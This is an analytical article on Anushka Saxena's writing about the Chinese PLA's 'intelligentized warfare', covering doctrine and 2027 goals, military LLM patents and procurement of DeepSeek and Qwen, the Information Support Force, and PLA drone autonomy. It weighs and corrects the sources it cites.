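# Anushka Saxena on the People's Liberation Army and Intelligentized Warfare

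## What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare, and how Saxena reads its texts

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's term for war fought with artificial intelligence built into weapons, headquarters, intelligence work and supply systems. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's army, navy, air force and rocket force, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. The PLA treats intelligentization (智能化) as the third stage of its modernization, after mechanization and informatization.

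Anushka Saxena is an Indian analyst who follows this process through Chinese texts. Her Takshashila Institution staff page, *Anushka Saxena*, lists her as an Associate Fellow in the Bengaluru think tank's Geostrategy Programme, with research on the PLA and its reforms, China–Taiwan relations and Indian foreign policy. She also curates the weekly newsletter Eye on China. Most of her writing on intelligentization consists of short posts and columns.

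### Three stages and one ship

Suppose the PLA wants to find and sink an enemy warship several hundred kilometres off the coast.

Mechanization means equipping a force with modern vehicles, ships, aircraft and weapons. A mechanized force sends out a patrol aircraft, whose crew pick up the ship on radar and radio its position to headquarters. Officers there mark a chart and send bombers. The position is out of date by the time the bombers arrive, so their crews have to find the ship again.

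Informatization (信息化) means linking sensors, weapons and headquarters through digital networks. A satellite, a coastal radar and a drone can then all report into one shared picture, and a missile crew on land can fire at a ship it hasn't seen itself. *怎么看加快先进战斗力建设* (Long, Yin and Sun, 2026), a PLA Daily study guide for the troops, reports that in early 2026 the amphibious assault ship Hainan merged intelligence from the army, air force and rocket force into a single view of the battlefield while directing a troop-delivery exercise. Saxena took up the theme in a 2024 column for Nikkei Asia, just after the PLA split its Strategic Support Force into three, one of them a new Information Support Force. According to the Takshashila Institution's summary, the column connects that change to Xi Jinping's concept of information as a central element of modern warfare.

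People still do most of the thinking in an informatized force. Analysts pick out the warship from the tankers and fishing boats, and staff officers work out which battery should fire. In an intelligentized force, software does much of that work. Algorithms classify the radar returns and images, predict where the ship will be when a missile arrives, and propose a mix of launchers, decoys and jamming for a commander to approve. The missiles or drones may then divide the targets among themselves in flight.

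PLA theorists write of "system-of-systems" warfare, in which each side is a network of forces and wins by disabling the nodes the other depends on. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, means using data from every domain to find the weak points and strike them precisely. A Takshashila post, *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), points out that both concepts assume large-scale use of AI to combine surveillance with operational data, identify vulnerable nodes and recommend strikes. In the ship example, the software might recommend jamming the aircraft that feeds the ship data instead of attacking the ship.

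The stages overlap. In an interview with Guo (2026) for the Global Times article *国防支出首提“智能化”*, military expert Zhang Junshe described mechanization as the base, informatization as the leading element and intelligentization as the direction of travel. This fits the engineering too, since a targeting algorithm is useless without data links, which are useless without missiles. The PLA's own writers worry about how well the stages connect. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a PLA Daily commentary of 25 November, Zhang Xicheng (2026) warned that smart equipment that receives no data is just a scattering of "technological ornaments". Zhang Xicheng added that some units still use their new intelligent platforms with the habits of mechanized war.

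### How the idea became official

Chinese officers were debating the idea before the Party adopted it. In 2016 the journal China Military Science summarized a workshop on what the victory of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, over the champion Lee Sedol meant for military command. Xi gave the idea political standing in October 2017, when he called for faster development of military intelligentization in his report to the 19th Party Congress. The government's 2019 defence white paper, as quoted in MP-IDSA's *The PLA and Intelligentised Warfare*, more cautiously described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

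Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees a decisive turn in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University. Informatization had shaped PLA thought since the 1990s, and Mayer argues that the new edition made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. This is probably too strong as a description of the whole PLA. A textbook shows what the university teaches officers, but it is not an order to the force, and later official writing still refers to informatization. In October 2026, Long and colleagues still described war as evolving towards "informatized and intelligentized" forms.

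Xi was more concrete at the 20th Party Congress in October 2022. In a passage of his report quoted in CCTV News's *八一建军节前夕这次集体学习，传递了哪些重要信息？* (2026), he called for a larger share of forces in new domains, faster development of unmanned intelligent combat forces, and coordinated building and use of the "network information system". Such reports matter because orders follow from them. Xi inspected the PLA's joint operations command centre within weeks and told the force to study the congress's principles and put them into practice, as Jash (2023) records in *CCP's 20th Congress*.

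Intelligentization entered budget language later. In March 2026, the spokesman for the military delegation to China's legislature named it among the priorities for defence spending, alongside the two older stages. Guo reported that this was the first time it had been included.

### 2027, 2035 and 2049

In an NDTV column on 13 August 2026, *China's PLA Is Entering A Dangerous New Phase*, Saxena described the timetable as a "new three-step strategy". By 2027 the PLA should basically complete informatization and "enter the advanced stage of intelligentisation". By 2035 it should basically achieve defence modernization, and by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, it should be a world-class military. The second and third steps match what Xi announced in 2017, except that Xi set the third for the middle of the century rather than 2049 specifically.

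The 2027 step matches less well. That year is the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding, and Chinese officials call the target the centenary goal. The Politburo, the Party's leading body, held a study session on the subject on 30 July 2026. According to *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), the English account from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi urged the PLA to fulfil the centenary goals and make "decisive progress" in basically realizing modernization. The Chinese account, *强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), has Xi asking the force to build an intelligentized military system "gradually" (逐步), and names no stage of intelligentization for the PLA to reach by 2027.

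The Party's planning language doesn't either. Its recommendations for the 2026–30 plan, which Guo quotes, call for faster "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. In *中共提出「建軍百年奮鬥目標」意圖、內涵及影響*, the Taiwanese military authors Chen, Liu and Chang (2021) found the same three elements in the centenary goal soon after the Party announced it. Zhang Junshe told Guo in March 2026 that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made important progress on informatization, while intelligentization had "only just started" (刚刚起步). The PLA would therefore have to move very fast to reach an advanced stage of intelligentization in 2027.

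Saxena's column gives no source for "advanced stage", and the official wording supports only a weaker goal of progress on all three fronts by 2027, with intelligentization the least advanced. Her phrase could be read as describing an ambition, since she also lists the slow pace of intelligentization first among the PLA's unresolved problems, and a force can be slow because its target is hard to reach. Loose paraphrase of these goals is common. *State Media Signaled Purges Prior to Zhang Youxia's Demise* (Hope, 2026), for example, dates the "world-class military" goal to 2027, a couple of decades early.

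The correction doesn't affect her larger argument that 2027 is "not more than a capability milestone". She writes that an invasion of Taiwan is operationally "possible tomorrow", so the threat to prepare for is steady modernization, and focusing on a date distracts from it. In a post ten days earlier, *The Chinese PLA @ 99…* (2026), she described the milestone's two parts. The first is a force that can stay deployed, on long-range patrols and in grey-zone operations (coercion short of open fighting). She quotes a Chinese slogan that the PLA used to raise troops for a thousand days to use them for one, and now wants to use them for all thousand. The second is self-reliance in weapons technology, including weapons for "a potential Taiwan scenario".

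That last phrase shows how narrow the gap is between Saxena and those who put Taiwan at the centre. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* supports her reading of Chinese sources, reporting that Chinese analysts tie the goal to modernization, readiness and anti-corruption work and rarely mention unification with Taiwan. An awkward exception is a 2023 article by the vice president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, which makes the link explicitly. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon also reads 2027 as a requirement for capabilities, but one oriented toward coercing and possibly fighting Taiwan and any American and allied forces that intervene. Both sides therefore agree that the goal concerns capabilities but disagree over how far Taiwan defines it. A deadline for capabilities indicates when Xi would have a military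 option, but it is poor evidence of whether he would use it.

### The four levels

Saxena bases her account of what an intelligentized force would consist of on an explainer that Xinhua published on 3 August 2026. In the NDTV column, she draws from it "a four-level architecture" of perception, decision-making, operations and institutional support. She does not define each level, but the warship helps illustrate them.

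Perception means finding targets, using satellites, radars and software that can tell a destroyer from a tanker. Saxena reports the explainer's claim that in current warfare detection equals destruction, which would mean that the other levels depend on this one. Decision-making means using that information to choose what to strike and with what. Saxena says the endpoint "for now" is human–machine collaborative decision-making, in which the software ranks the options and a commander chooses.

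Chinese writers still debate how much the human contributes. The Takshashila post cites Wang Ronghui, a scholar formerly associated with the PLA's academy for armoured forces, who accepts that teaming with machines makes a force more efficient but argues that winning takes human initiative and creativity. Long and colleagues write that the weapon stands at the front, the person stays at the back, and human intelligence has been transplanted into the weapon. In Mayer's reading of the 2020 textbook, AI is meant to speed up centralized decisions, not to let junior officers make more of them. If that is right, the person approving the strike on the ship is far up the chain of command.

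Operations covers the forces that carry out the strike, and the explainer calls for unmanned and intelligent units to be treated as the main force. Institutional support is probably harder. Saxena reports demands that unmanned units get a fixed place in the PLA's organization, that they play the adversary in training, and that tactics carry them to "the last mile". Without this level, the PLA could have every sensor and missile in the example but no unit responsible for using them together.

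Zhang Xicheng, writing in November, made much the same division as the explainer when he asked the PLA to smooth the links between sensing, command and strike and to train people who understand both algorithms and tactics. Both texts say what the PLA should do, though, and the explainer lists poor integration among the PLA's present weaknesses.

### Which texts count

Saxena's use of Chinese sources implies a ranking, though she has not published a formal one. Politburo sessions, which outsiders know through Xinhua's accounts, rank highest. Xinhua's commentaries and explainers come next and interpret the leadership's wording for readers. Xinhua's *高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), a commentary from the day after the July session ended, repeats Xi's sentences almost word for word, then adds the explanation that system-of-systems combat is the main form of future war. PLA Daily commentaries come third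 and apply the party line to the troops, often in sharper language. The PLA Daily's Military Forum page (军事论坛), where writers propose ideas that nobody has yet adopted, ranks lowest.

At the top of this ladder, order and exact wording carry the meaning. Saxena notes that the July session put "political building", meaning the army's loyalty to the Party, ahead of combat effectiveness, and she concludes that loyalty outranks readiness. She has also written a longer study of the subject, *Three Political Reforms of the Chinese People's Liberation Army under Xi Jinping* (2024). Xinhua's account of the session does give that order, but it also reports Xi calling combat effectiveness the fundamental aim of modernization and the standard for testing it, so the order alone doesn't fully support her conclusion.

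Saxena's second reading has a bigger problem. She says the session admitted that low-quality development becomes a "burden" and a "hindrance" to the armed forces, and she takes this as the Party conceding that it wasted part of a decade's spending. Neither word appears in Xinhua's Chinese account of the session or in its commentary, though the account does stress quality and includes a call for tighter supervision of major projects. The harsher words may come from a lower-level commentary. If so, they are a writer's frank opinion rather than an admission by the Politburo, a difference that matters under Saxena's own way of weighing sources.

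Saxena is more careful with the least authoritative texts. In *It's The Rules, Stupid*, published in her newsletter in late July 2026, she discusses a Military Forum article on "rules warfare" (规则战) and begins with where it appeared. She calls the page the PLA's "semi-official intellectual marketplace", a place for ideas that are still being developed and are promoted by officials with some stake in them. She then turns to the byline, Jun Tan (君潭), a pseudonym new to her. She translates it as "Gentlemen's Pool" and suspects it is a group of enthusiasts writing together. Her guess looks sound, because the name is also a homophone of 军坛, a natural contraction of "Military Forum", and Chinese official outlets often sign collective pieces with puns of this kind.

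She then turned to Jun Tan's argument, which is that rules used to limit war and have now become weapons in it. Tan argues that a country whose technical standards are adopted worldwide can shut a rival's technology out of markets. If the country's reading of international law also prevails, its own actions count as compliant and the rival's count as violations. The rival must then either "break rules and be punished, or follow the rules and be subordinated."

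The article's talk of "long cycles" and patient effort reminds Saxena more of Mao's *On Protracted War* than of current PLA doctrine, which prepares for short, intense fighting. She also notes that Jun Tan describes hegemonic powers as exploiting existing rules and late-developing countries as writing new ones, a division of roles that flatters China. She objects that if every standards body is a battlefield, the word "war" no longer distinguishes anything. She adds that Beijing would contradict its claim to defend an order centred on the United Nations if the idea moved up from Military Forum into the PLA's political work.

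Saxena concludes that a Military Forum article "may not exactly be doctrine". She then checks it against what the Chinese state has done, citing the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and the Data Security Law of 2021 and several recent decrees, and finds it "all the more believable" that Beijing already backs the article's intent. This is the right kind of check, because laws are stronger evidence than essays, but it proves less than she would like. The laws show a government equipping itself to counter foreign sanctions, which it could do without any theory of rules warfare or any role for the PLA. Hope, who reads the PLA Daily for signs of coming purges, calls such work "an inexact science" whose conclusions can often be verified only afterwards. A clearer sign of official backing for rules warfare would be the phrase itself appearing in a more authoritative source, such as a Xinhua commentary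 or an account of a Politburo session.

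## AI in intelligence and command, and the civilian firms behind it

Much of the PLA's interest in large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, concerns staff work. The January 2026 Takshashila Institution post describes an intended process in which a "military LLM", a language model adapted to military tasks, takes in five kinds of intelligence and produces finished reports, early warnings and recommendations for a commander.

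The five kinds are open-source intelligence (anything public), human intelligence (agents' reports), signals intelligence (intercepted communications and radar emissions), geospatial intelligence (maps and satellite images) and technical intelligence (knowledge of foreign weapons). In the enemy warship example, a hobbyist's photograph shows the ship leaving port, an agent reports its orders, a listening station picks up its radar, a satellite fixes its position and a technical file gives the range of its missiles. Analysts might spend hours combining these. The LLM should do it in minutes, warn that the ship's missiles will be able to reach the coast by dawn, and suggest a response.

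A photograph used as a source may be fake, and one rumour copied onto ten websites can look like ten confirmations. The AI model summarising these sources may also invent a detail and state it as smoothly as the true ones. A recommendation based on its report then passes the mistake on to the commander. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of Chinese patents, journals and purchasing records for the security company Recorded Future, cites a 2024 paper by military and civilian researchers who judged that current LLMs hallucinate too much to be used directly on open-source material. In another paper that year, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences warned of "catastrophic consequences" if commanders rely on such tools without allowing for their limits.

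### Where the military LLM comes from

The Takshashila post names no source for its example. The same five kinds of intelligence appear, in the same order, in a patent that Haver describes at length. The Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, an institute of the state-owned arms maker NORINCO, applied for it in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. (Haver's list of key findings gives December 2024, probably a slip, since that is when a different institute filed another patent in the same study.)

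The academy's engineers start with ChatGLM, an open model from the company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They organize each kind of intelligence differently, mapping agents' contacts as a network, for example, and intercepted signals as a time series. From this they build nine datasets, which they use both to supply the model with current intelligence and to fine-tune it, or train it further on a narrower task. The current intelligence is kept in a store that is updated in real time and searched for relevant items when someone asks a question. The fine-tuning uses worked examples checked by military specialists. Users then fill in templates that give the model a role, an instruction, context, data and the form of answer they want. With one template, the model helps a commander in the middle of an operation plan the next move for each possible outcome.

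A PLA Daily article of August 2024 compared large models to encyclopedias because the models are limited to their training data. The store of current intelligence helps with this by letting a model look up recent reports, but it doesn't help when those reports are false.

A granted patent shows that examiners thought the method was new enough to protect, but not that anyone built the system, and Haver reports no purchase or deployment of it. The post also describes the builders as "university-affiliated researchers" and the models as based on those of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Neither description fits an arms maker's institute working with ChatGLM. Other projects in Haver's study fit those details better.

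| Detail in the post | Closest match in Haver's evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of intelligence, with warnings and advice for commanders | The ordnance academy's patent, using ChatGLM | Proposal |
| University-affiliated researchers | Academy of Military Sciences staff and two civilian universities, using Meta's Llama on open sources | Experimental model |
| DeepSeek-based model | Open-source intelligence model from the company TRS | Supplied to the PLA, according to TRS |
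| Science and technology intelligence | A state shipbuilding institute's tender for tools to process documents and training text | Purchase sought |

The post seems to conflate two systems, and a reader could conclude that a DeepSeek model already combines spies' reports with satellite images for PLA commanders. The documents support only a patent for such a system and, separately, a commercial tool for searching and summarizing public information. Claims about the commercial tool also need some caution, because the two PLA customers Haver names for it are military universities, and Haver warns that companies selling these products have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

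### Weak nodes, strike packages and jamming

The other uses in the post are closer to the fighting. Software can look for weak nodes in an enemy force by representing it as a network. Radars, relay aircraft, headquarters and fuel depots are the nodes, and data or supplies move along the links between them. The software removes each node in turn and estimates how much worse the rest of the network performs. It might then recommend jamming the aircraft that sends the warship its data.

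But the result depends on the links the PLA can see. If the ship also has a satellite link that the PLA never noticed, jamming the aircraft achieves little and gives away the jammer's position. Some nodes also do more than one job. A satellite that warns of conventional missiles may also warn of nuclear ones, so an attack on it could look like the start of a nuclear war. A program that scores nodes only by their effect on the battle would not account for that risk.

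A strike package is the mix of aircraft, missiles, decoys and jammers used in one attack. Software can compare far more combinations than a human staff, but its plans may be too aggressive. PLA researchers cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes produced high-risk tactical advice, including over-aggressive target assignments. They still preferred V3 to DeepSeek's R1 for small platforms because it was more compact. That reason is odd because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions are the same size. Either the researchers meant one of the smaller models derived from R1, or someone confused the two models.

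Electronic warfare needs a different kind of AI. A classifier learns to identify radars by their frequency, the length of their pulses and the gaps between them. Another program chooses a jamming signal and adjusts it according to how the radar responds. However, navies keep some radar settings for wartime, so a classifier trained on peacetime recordings may receive signals unlike any in its training data. The system may also mistake a decoy for a real radar, or jam its own side.

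This work suits small, fast programs better than LLMs. Writers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology see a role for DeepSeek at a higher level, combining radar, satellite and drone data into a picture of the whole radio environment and suggesting countermeasures. Speed is a problem here too. Defence institute evaluations cited by the Jamestown Foundation found that DeepSeek's response times fluctuated, but the samples were too small to inspire much confidence.

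### Military-civil fusion and its successor

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and industry between the civilian economy and the military. According to the Takshashila post, this policy is why the PLA can move quickly in AI, since general-purpose AI spread first through Chinese commerce and military institutes can draw on it. Typically, a PLA unit publishes a requirement, and a private company with clearance for classified work wins the contract and installs a commercial model on Chinese hardware inside a military network.

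In the August 2026 NDTV column, Saxena writes that the "Integrated National Strategic System and Capabilities" can be understood as a modern successor to military-civil fusion. She says the messages around the PLA's anniversary presented it as the only route to combat effectiveness. She is right about the vocabulary, since Xi used both terms in his 2017 report to the Party Congress but dropped military-civil fusion from his 2022 report. By then, Washington had cited military-civil fusion as a reason for sanctions.

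"Successor" describes the policy less exactly. In 2017 the integrated system was the goal, and fusion was one of the ways to reach it. The newer term is also broader, covering the alignment of national strategy and planning as well as technology transfer. The older practice continues under it, and Takshashila's own posts in 2026 still use the term "military-civil fusion".

The US government has responded through Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, under which the Pentagon lists Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* counts 134 companies on the 2025 list and a net increase of 54 in June 2026, after ten removals. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOD Adds Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H Chinese Military Companies* reports that the additions included Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, the search company Baidu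 and the robot maker Unitree. Saxena argues that repeated listings of state defence firms push Beijing towards self-reliance and make it more urgent to get research onto the battlefield.

A listing, though, can do little about the models themselves. Qwen, DeepSeek and ChatGLM are open-weight models, so anyone can download the numbers they learned in training and run the models on their own machines. The PLA doesn't need a contract with Alibaba to use Qwen, and neither does Airbnb, which told congressional investigators that it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States and has never paid a Chinese developer for one.

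There is also some evidence that Chinese military researchers use American companies' AI models. Haver found PLA patent applications that refer to models from Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defence. Haver also infers that the shipbuilding institute probably wanted OpenAI technology because its tender asked for an "OpenAI interface", but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since many other companies' models, including DeepSeek's, accept requests in OpenAI's format.

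The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026) argues that relying on civilian suppliers also makes military supply systems more vulnerable. The AI that schedules deliveries needs a constant flow of data from dispersed units. Commercial software gives an enemy more ways to break into the system, and an intruder could corrupt the schedule without physically attacking the trucks.

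### Commercial models in PLA contracts

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, and Haver found the first PLA purchasing document to name it in February. Haver found more than 150 references by late May, though some were repeat mentions in the same documents. In October 2025 the Jamestown study counted dozens of separate documents from the previous six months. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that year indicating DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study.

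The Jamestown study puts the PLA's purchasing platform at around 25,000 notices a day, so even a hundred DeepSeek documents in six months would be about one in 45,000, though most of those notices presumably have nothing to do with computing. The documents show a new interest spreading quickly, but they provide little evidence of how much of the PLA uses the models.

Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts in the Jamestown study. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds servers around Huawei chips. Its defence contracts are for AI hardware, so a "DeepSeek contract" may only be for servers that can run DeepSeek, with no decision about what the model will do. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), so its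 performance claims may also be unreliable.

The fullest recent evidence comes from Congress. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on the use of Chinese models by American businesses, with an annex on Zhipu and the PLA. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) sets out the purchasing records behind it:

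- In October 2024, a notice asked for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where users could adapt them.
- In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May, a request for comments named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models, all to run on an internal network with no internet access.
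- On 2 July, a notice asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support clinical decisions.
- On 10 July, another specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

By 2026, several notices named more than one model, which suggests that some buyers now treat the models as interchangeable. That would make it hard to cut off the PLA by pressuring any single developer.

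In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province had already asked for a cyber range with DeepSeek and the same two functions, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The later notice might be for a second range, repeat a failed purchase or borrow the earlier wording, so it would be a mistake to count the two as separate successes. Neither notice proves that the technology works. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, accordingly read thousands of earlier notices as a guide to the PLA's priorities and ambitions. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

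Their most striking claim is that Zhipu's Beijing headquarters received several visits, most recently in August 2026, from people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which the committees understand to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and the company, but they do not say what was discussed. Zhipu's newest open-weight model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which would explain the bureau's interest, but the bureau could have downloaded that model without visiting. If the visits had a technical purpose, it was more likely to get help adapting the model or an early look at the next one.

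### The Information Support Force

An LLM that draws on five kinds of intelligence needs networks to carry that intelligence between services. Providing them is largely the job of the Information Support Force, which China created on 19 April 2024 along with the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force. In a Nikkei Asia column, Saxena interpreted the reorganization as a sign of how Xi sees war.

The official language supports her. At the founding ceremony, Xi called the new force a key support for the "network information system", the same system he had told the Party Congress to develop in 2022. He also placed the force directly under the Central Military Commission. Its work had previously been one task among several in a larger organization.

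A less flattering explanation also fits the facts. Xi himself created the Strategic Support Force in 2015 to bring space, cyber and electronic warfare together. Dissolving it so soon suggests that it disappointed him, perhaps because its parts had little to do with one another or because the top leadership wanted closer control. Both explanations can be true, since a leader who cared less about information would have had less reason to fix the organization that handled it. The reform is good evidence of what Xi values, but it doesn't show whether the army, navy and rocket force now share their data any better, which an LLM depends on.

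### How much the human decides

Chinese military writers mostly want a person to keep the final decision, but for different reasons. Wang Ronghui argues that human initiative and creativity help win wars, an argument that would weaken if software began to produce better plans than officers do. Other Chinese analysts in the Jamestown study worry that nobody can follow "black-box" reasoning, which would leave it unclear who is responsible for a killing. Better software wouldn't solve that problem, and might make it worse by giving officers less reason to check.

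The Takshashila post discusses a PLA Daily article, almost certainly one by Hu Xiaofeng from March 2023, that proposed using ChatGPT for data analysis, decision support and language processing. The post warns that soldiers in a conflict might come to follow LLMs' advice instead of their peacetime norms and training manuals. Haver's summary of Hu's article includes the benefits but no such warning, so the warning may be the post's own. Either way, the concern is sound, because a rule that a senior commander must approve every strike does not cover a platoon leader who asks a chatbot which road to take. Such use also conflicts with the centralized command that Mayer found in the PLA's 2020 textbook, because a model small enough to run on a local machine gives junior officers a source of advice outside the chain of command.

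The post also observes that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around the force's lack of combat experience. That view is hard to reconcile with Wang's argument. China last fought a major war in 1979, and an officer who has never been in combat has little experience to draw on when deciding whether to overrule a machine's confident-sounding advice. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences proposed sensible precautions, including gradual introduction, testing after each step, and ways to trace where a model's statements come from, but these take time that a staff tracking a moving warship may not have.

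Political bias also introduces errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch, because they will probably share the bias. Researchers at China's police university have warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work, and developers who want PLA contracts have a strong incentive to offer more politically orthodox models. Haver points out that a model trained on ideologically slanted analysis will produce more of it, and could strengthen a reported habit in China's intelligence services of assuming the worst about foreigners.

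## Drones and autonomous weapons

An officer can more easily ignore a chatbot's advice than overrule a drone that has already begun its attack, especially if the enemy has jammed the radio link. Saxena's longest work on intelligentization, *China’s Approach to Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Drone Autonomy* (2023), is a slide document of almost 80 pages that surveys the PLA's drones and identifies those that could do part of their work without a pilot. Some of what she listed as a test or a plan has since reached PLA bases.

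### From remote control to swarms

Chinese planners wanted autonomous drones well before the PLA had them. Saxena begins in 2015, when the state agency for defence industry wrote intelligentization into its ten-year plan. A year later it encouraged private firms to help make advanced weapons such as drones. The government's 2017 AI plan called for "autonomous collaborative control", which she explains as a swarm carrying out a joint task in changing conditions without human help. In the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, PLA officers could read that operations were becoming inseparable from intelligent unmanned systems. (Saxena credits that textbook to the wrong institution, the Academy of Military Sciences.)

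Saxena quotes a 2023 report by Research Capital, a Chinese firm, which rated the intelligence of China's military drones as "relatively low" and said they were mostly remote-controlled or pre-programmed. The firm's analysts hoped that AI would eventually run the whole "kill chain" of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, so that drones would not lose time waiting for orders from the ground.

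Saxena relies on Research Capital's contrast between remote or pre-programmed control and autonomous control, rather than a numbered scale of autonomy. To attack the enemy warship with a remotely piloted drone, for example, someone on shore flies the drone by radio, watches its video, picks out the ship and fires. If the ship jams the radio link, the pilot loses control of the drone.

A more autonomous drone does some of these jobs itself. It may take off, follow a route and land after a single command, or keep its camera on a ship the pilot has chosen. These abilities are separate, so a drone that navigates well may still be unable to tell a destroyer from a ferry.

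Drones in a swarm share information and divide the work, whereas drones that each fly a fixed route are only a salvo, however many there are. In a swarm attack on a ship, for example, one drone watches the ship, two jam its radar and the rest attack from different sides. If the ship shoots down a jammer, another drone takes over its job.

The later *Assessing Operations and ‘Jointness’ in the PLA Western Theater Command* (Saxena, 2024) comes closest in Saxena's work to offering a scale. It takes three stages of intelligentization from a 2021 commentary on the People's Daily website. In the first, people lead with unmanned support. In the second, unmanned systems lead with human support. In the third, there are "rules with human, actions without human". The stages describe who is in charge rather than how capable the machine is, so a naval mine arguably meets the last one already, since people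 set the rules and the mine then acts without them.

Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *China's War Wolves*, find a similar idea in PLA writing, which they render as "human-set intent, machine-executed operations". But judging by its title, the article they cite is about foreign militaries, so it may describe what Chinese writers see abroad rather than what the PLA has decided to do. They argue more convincingly that PLA authors have published little on how people would keep control of fast machines when communications fail.

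### What was flying in 2023

Saxena mixes drones in service with prototypes and ideas. The table separates them. CETC is China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence company.

| System | What Saxena reports | Stage in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| BZK-005 and TB-001 | Reconnaissance flights around Taiwan, mapped by Taiwan's defence ministry | Fielded |
| WJ-700 | Self-checks and one-button take-off and landing; four reportedly sold to Algeria for $145 million | Reportedly fielded |
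| KVD-001 | Communications relay between helicopters near Taiwan in 2022 | Used in an exercise |
| FH-95 | Electronic jamming and deception | Tested |
| CETC swarms | 67 fixed-wing drones in 2016, 119 in 2017 and 200 in 2020; a launcher for 48 attack drones | Tested |
| AI fighter pilot | Better than human pilots in close combat, according to a 2023 paper | Simulated |
| Combat drones for the Type 076 assault ship | Jet-powered drones launched by electromagnetic catapult | Proposed |
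| FH-95, FH-97 and FH-92A together | One jams, a stealth drone breaks through the defences and the last follows up | Proposed |

The pattern supports Research Capital's low rating. The drones in regular use mostly did reconnaissance, and the WJ-700's autonomy, as Saxena describes it, covers take-off, landing and checking its own equipment. She calls the drone "human-on-the-loop", meaning that it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Swarms and AI pilots, which would make decisions in combat, existed only in trials and simulations.

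Saxena's weakest example is EHang, a company that flew 1,374 illuminated drones over Xi'an in 2018. She presents its shows as collective intelligence and sees evidence of AI in the way drones that fell out of formation landed by themselves. But a light show can follow preprogrammed routes, and landing after a fault is an ordinary safety feature. EHang also said outside interference had disrupted the GPS of 496 drones, more than a third of the display, and an enemy would cause such interference deliberately.

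### Drones opposite India

Saxena's case study of the Western Theater Command, which covers Xinjiang and Tibet, is mostly about where its drones are based. In Xinjiang, she places CH-5s at Aksu, BZK-005s, BZK-006s and GJ-1s at Hotan, and more drones alongside J-11 fighters at Kashgar, 475 km from the Karakoram Pass. In Tibet, the PLA reportedly kept three long-range drones at Shigatse airport during the 2017 standoff with India at Doklam. Satellite images from January 2022 showed drone hangars at the airport, which is about 155 km from the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border.

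Saxena calls the Shigatse drones both WZ-9 and WZ-7, but the name she gives them, Soaring Dragon, belongs to the WZ-7. She also gives the wrong date for a trial in Xinjiang in which remote operators used an armed GJ-2 to find and attack several targets in one sortie. She places it in August 2023, but her source is a Global Times report from September 2022.

None of the drones in the case study appears among Saxena's examples of autonomy. The harder problem in Tibet was the thin air, which gives wings and rotors less lift, and AI cannot change that. In 2020 the PLA tested a unit of nine drones for carrying hot food, water and medicine to troops on the plateau, where altitude and bad weather made the drones unstable.

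Better aircraft have since arrived. Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, reports in *Chinese Military Drones and Appreciated Employment in Western Theatre Command* that three GJ-11 stealth combat drones were at Shigatse in August and September 2025. Narang also places GJ-2s with a drone brigade at Malan and Hotan, and notes that they can take off from airfields as high as 3,800 metres, the altitude Saxena gives for Shigatse.

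In 2023 Saxena discussed the GJ-11 mainly as a weapon for aircraft carriers. In May 2026 she wrote a column on its naval version, the GJ-21, after a photograph of one in flight appeared online. According to NDTV's *'Hellish Difficulty'*, the GJ-21 probably costs a little over $30 million, compared with up to $80 million for a J-35 fighter, and a Chinese analyst thinks the Type 076 assault ship, which was then on its third sea trial, could carry up to 19 of them. Saxena still counted autonomous control among the drones' limitations.

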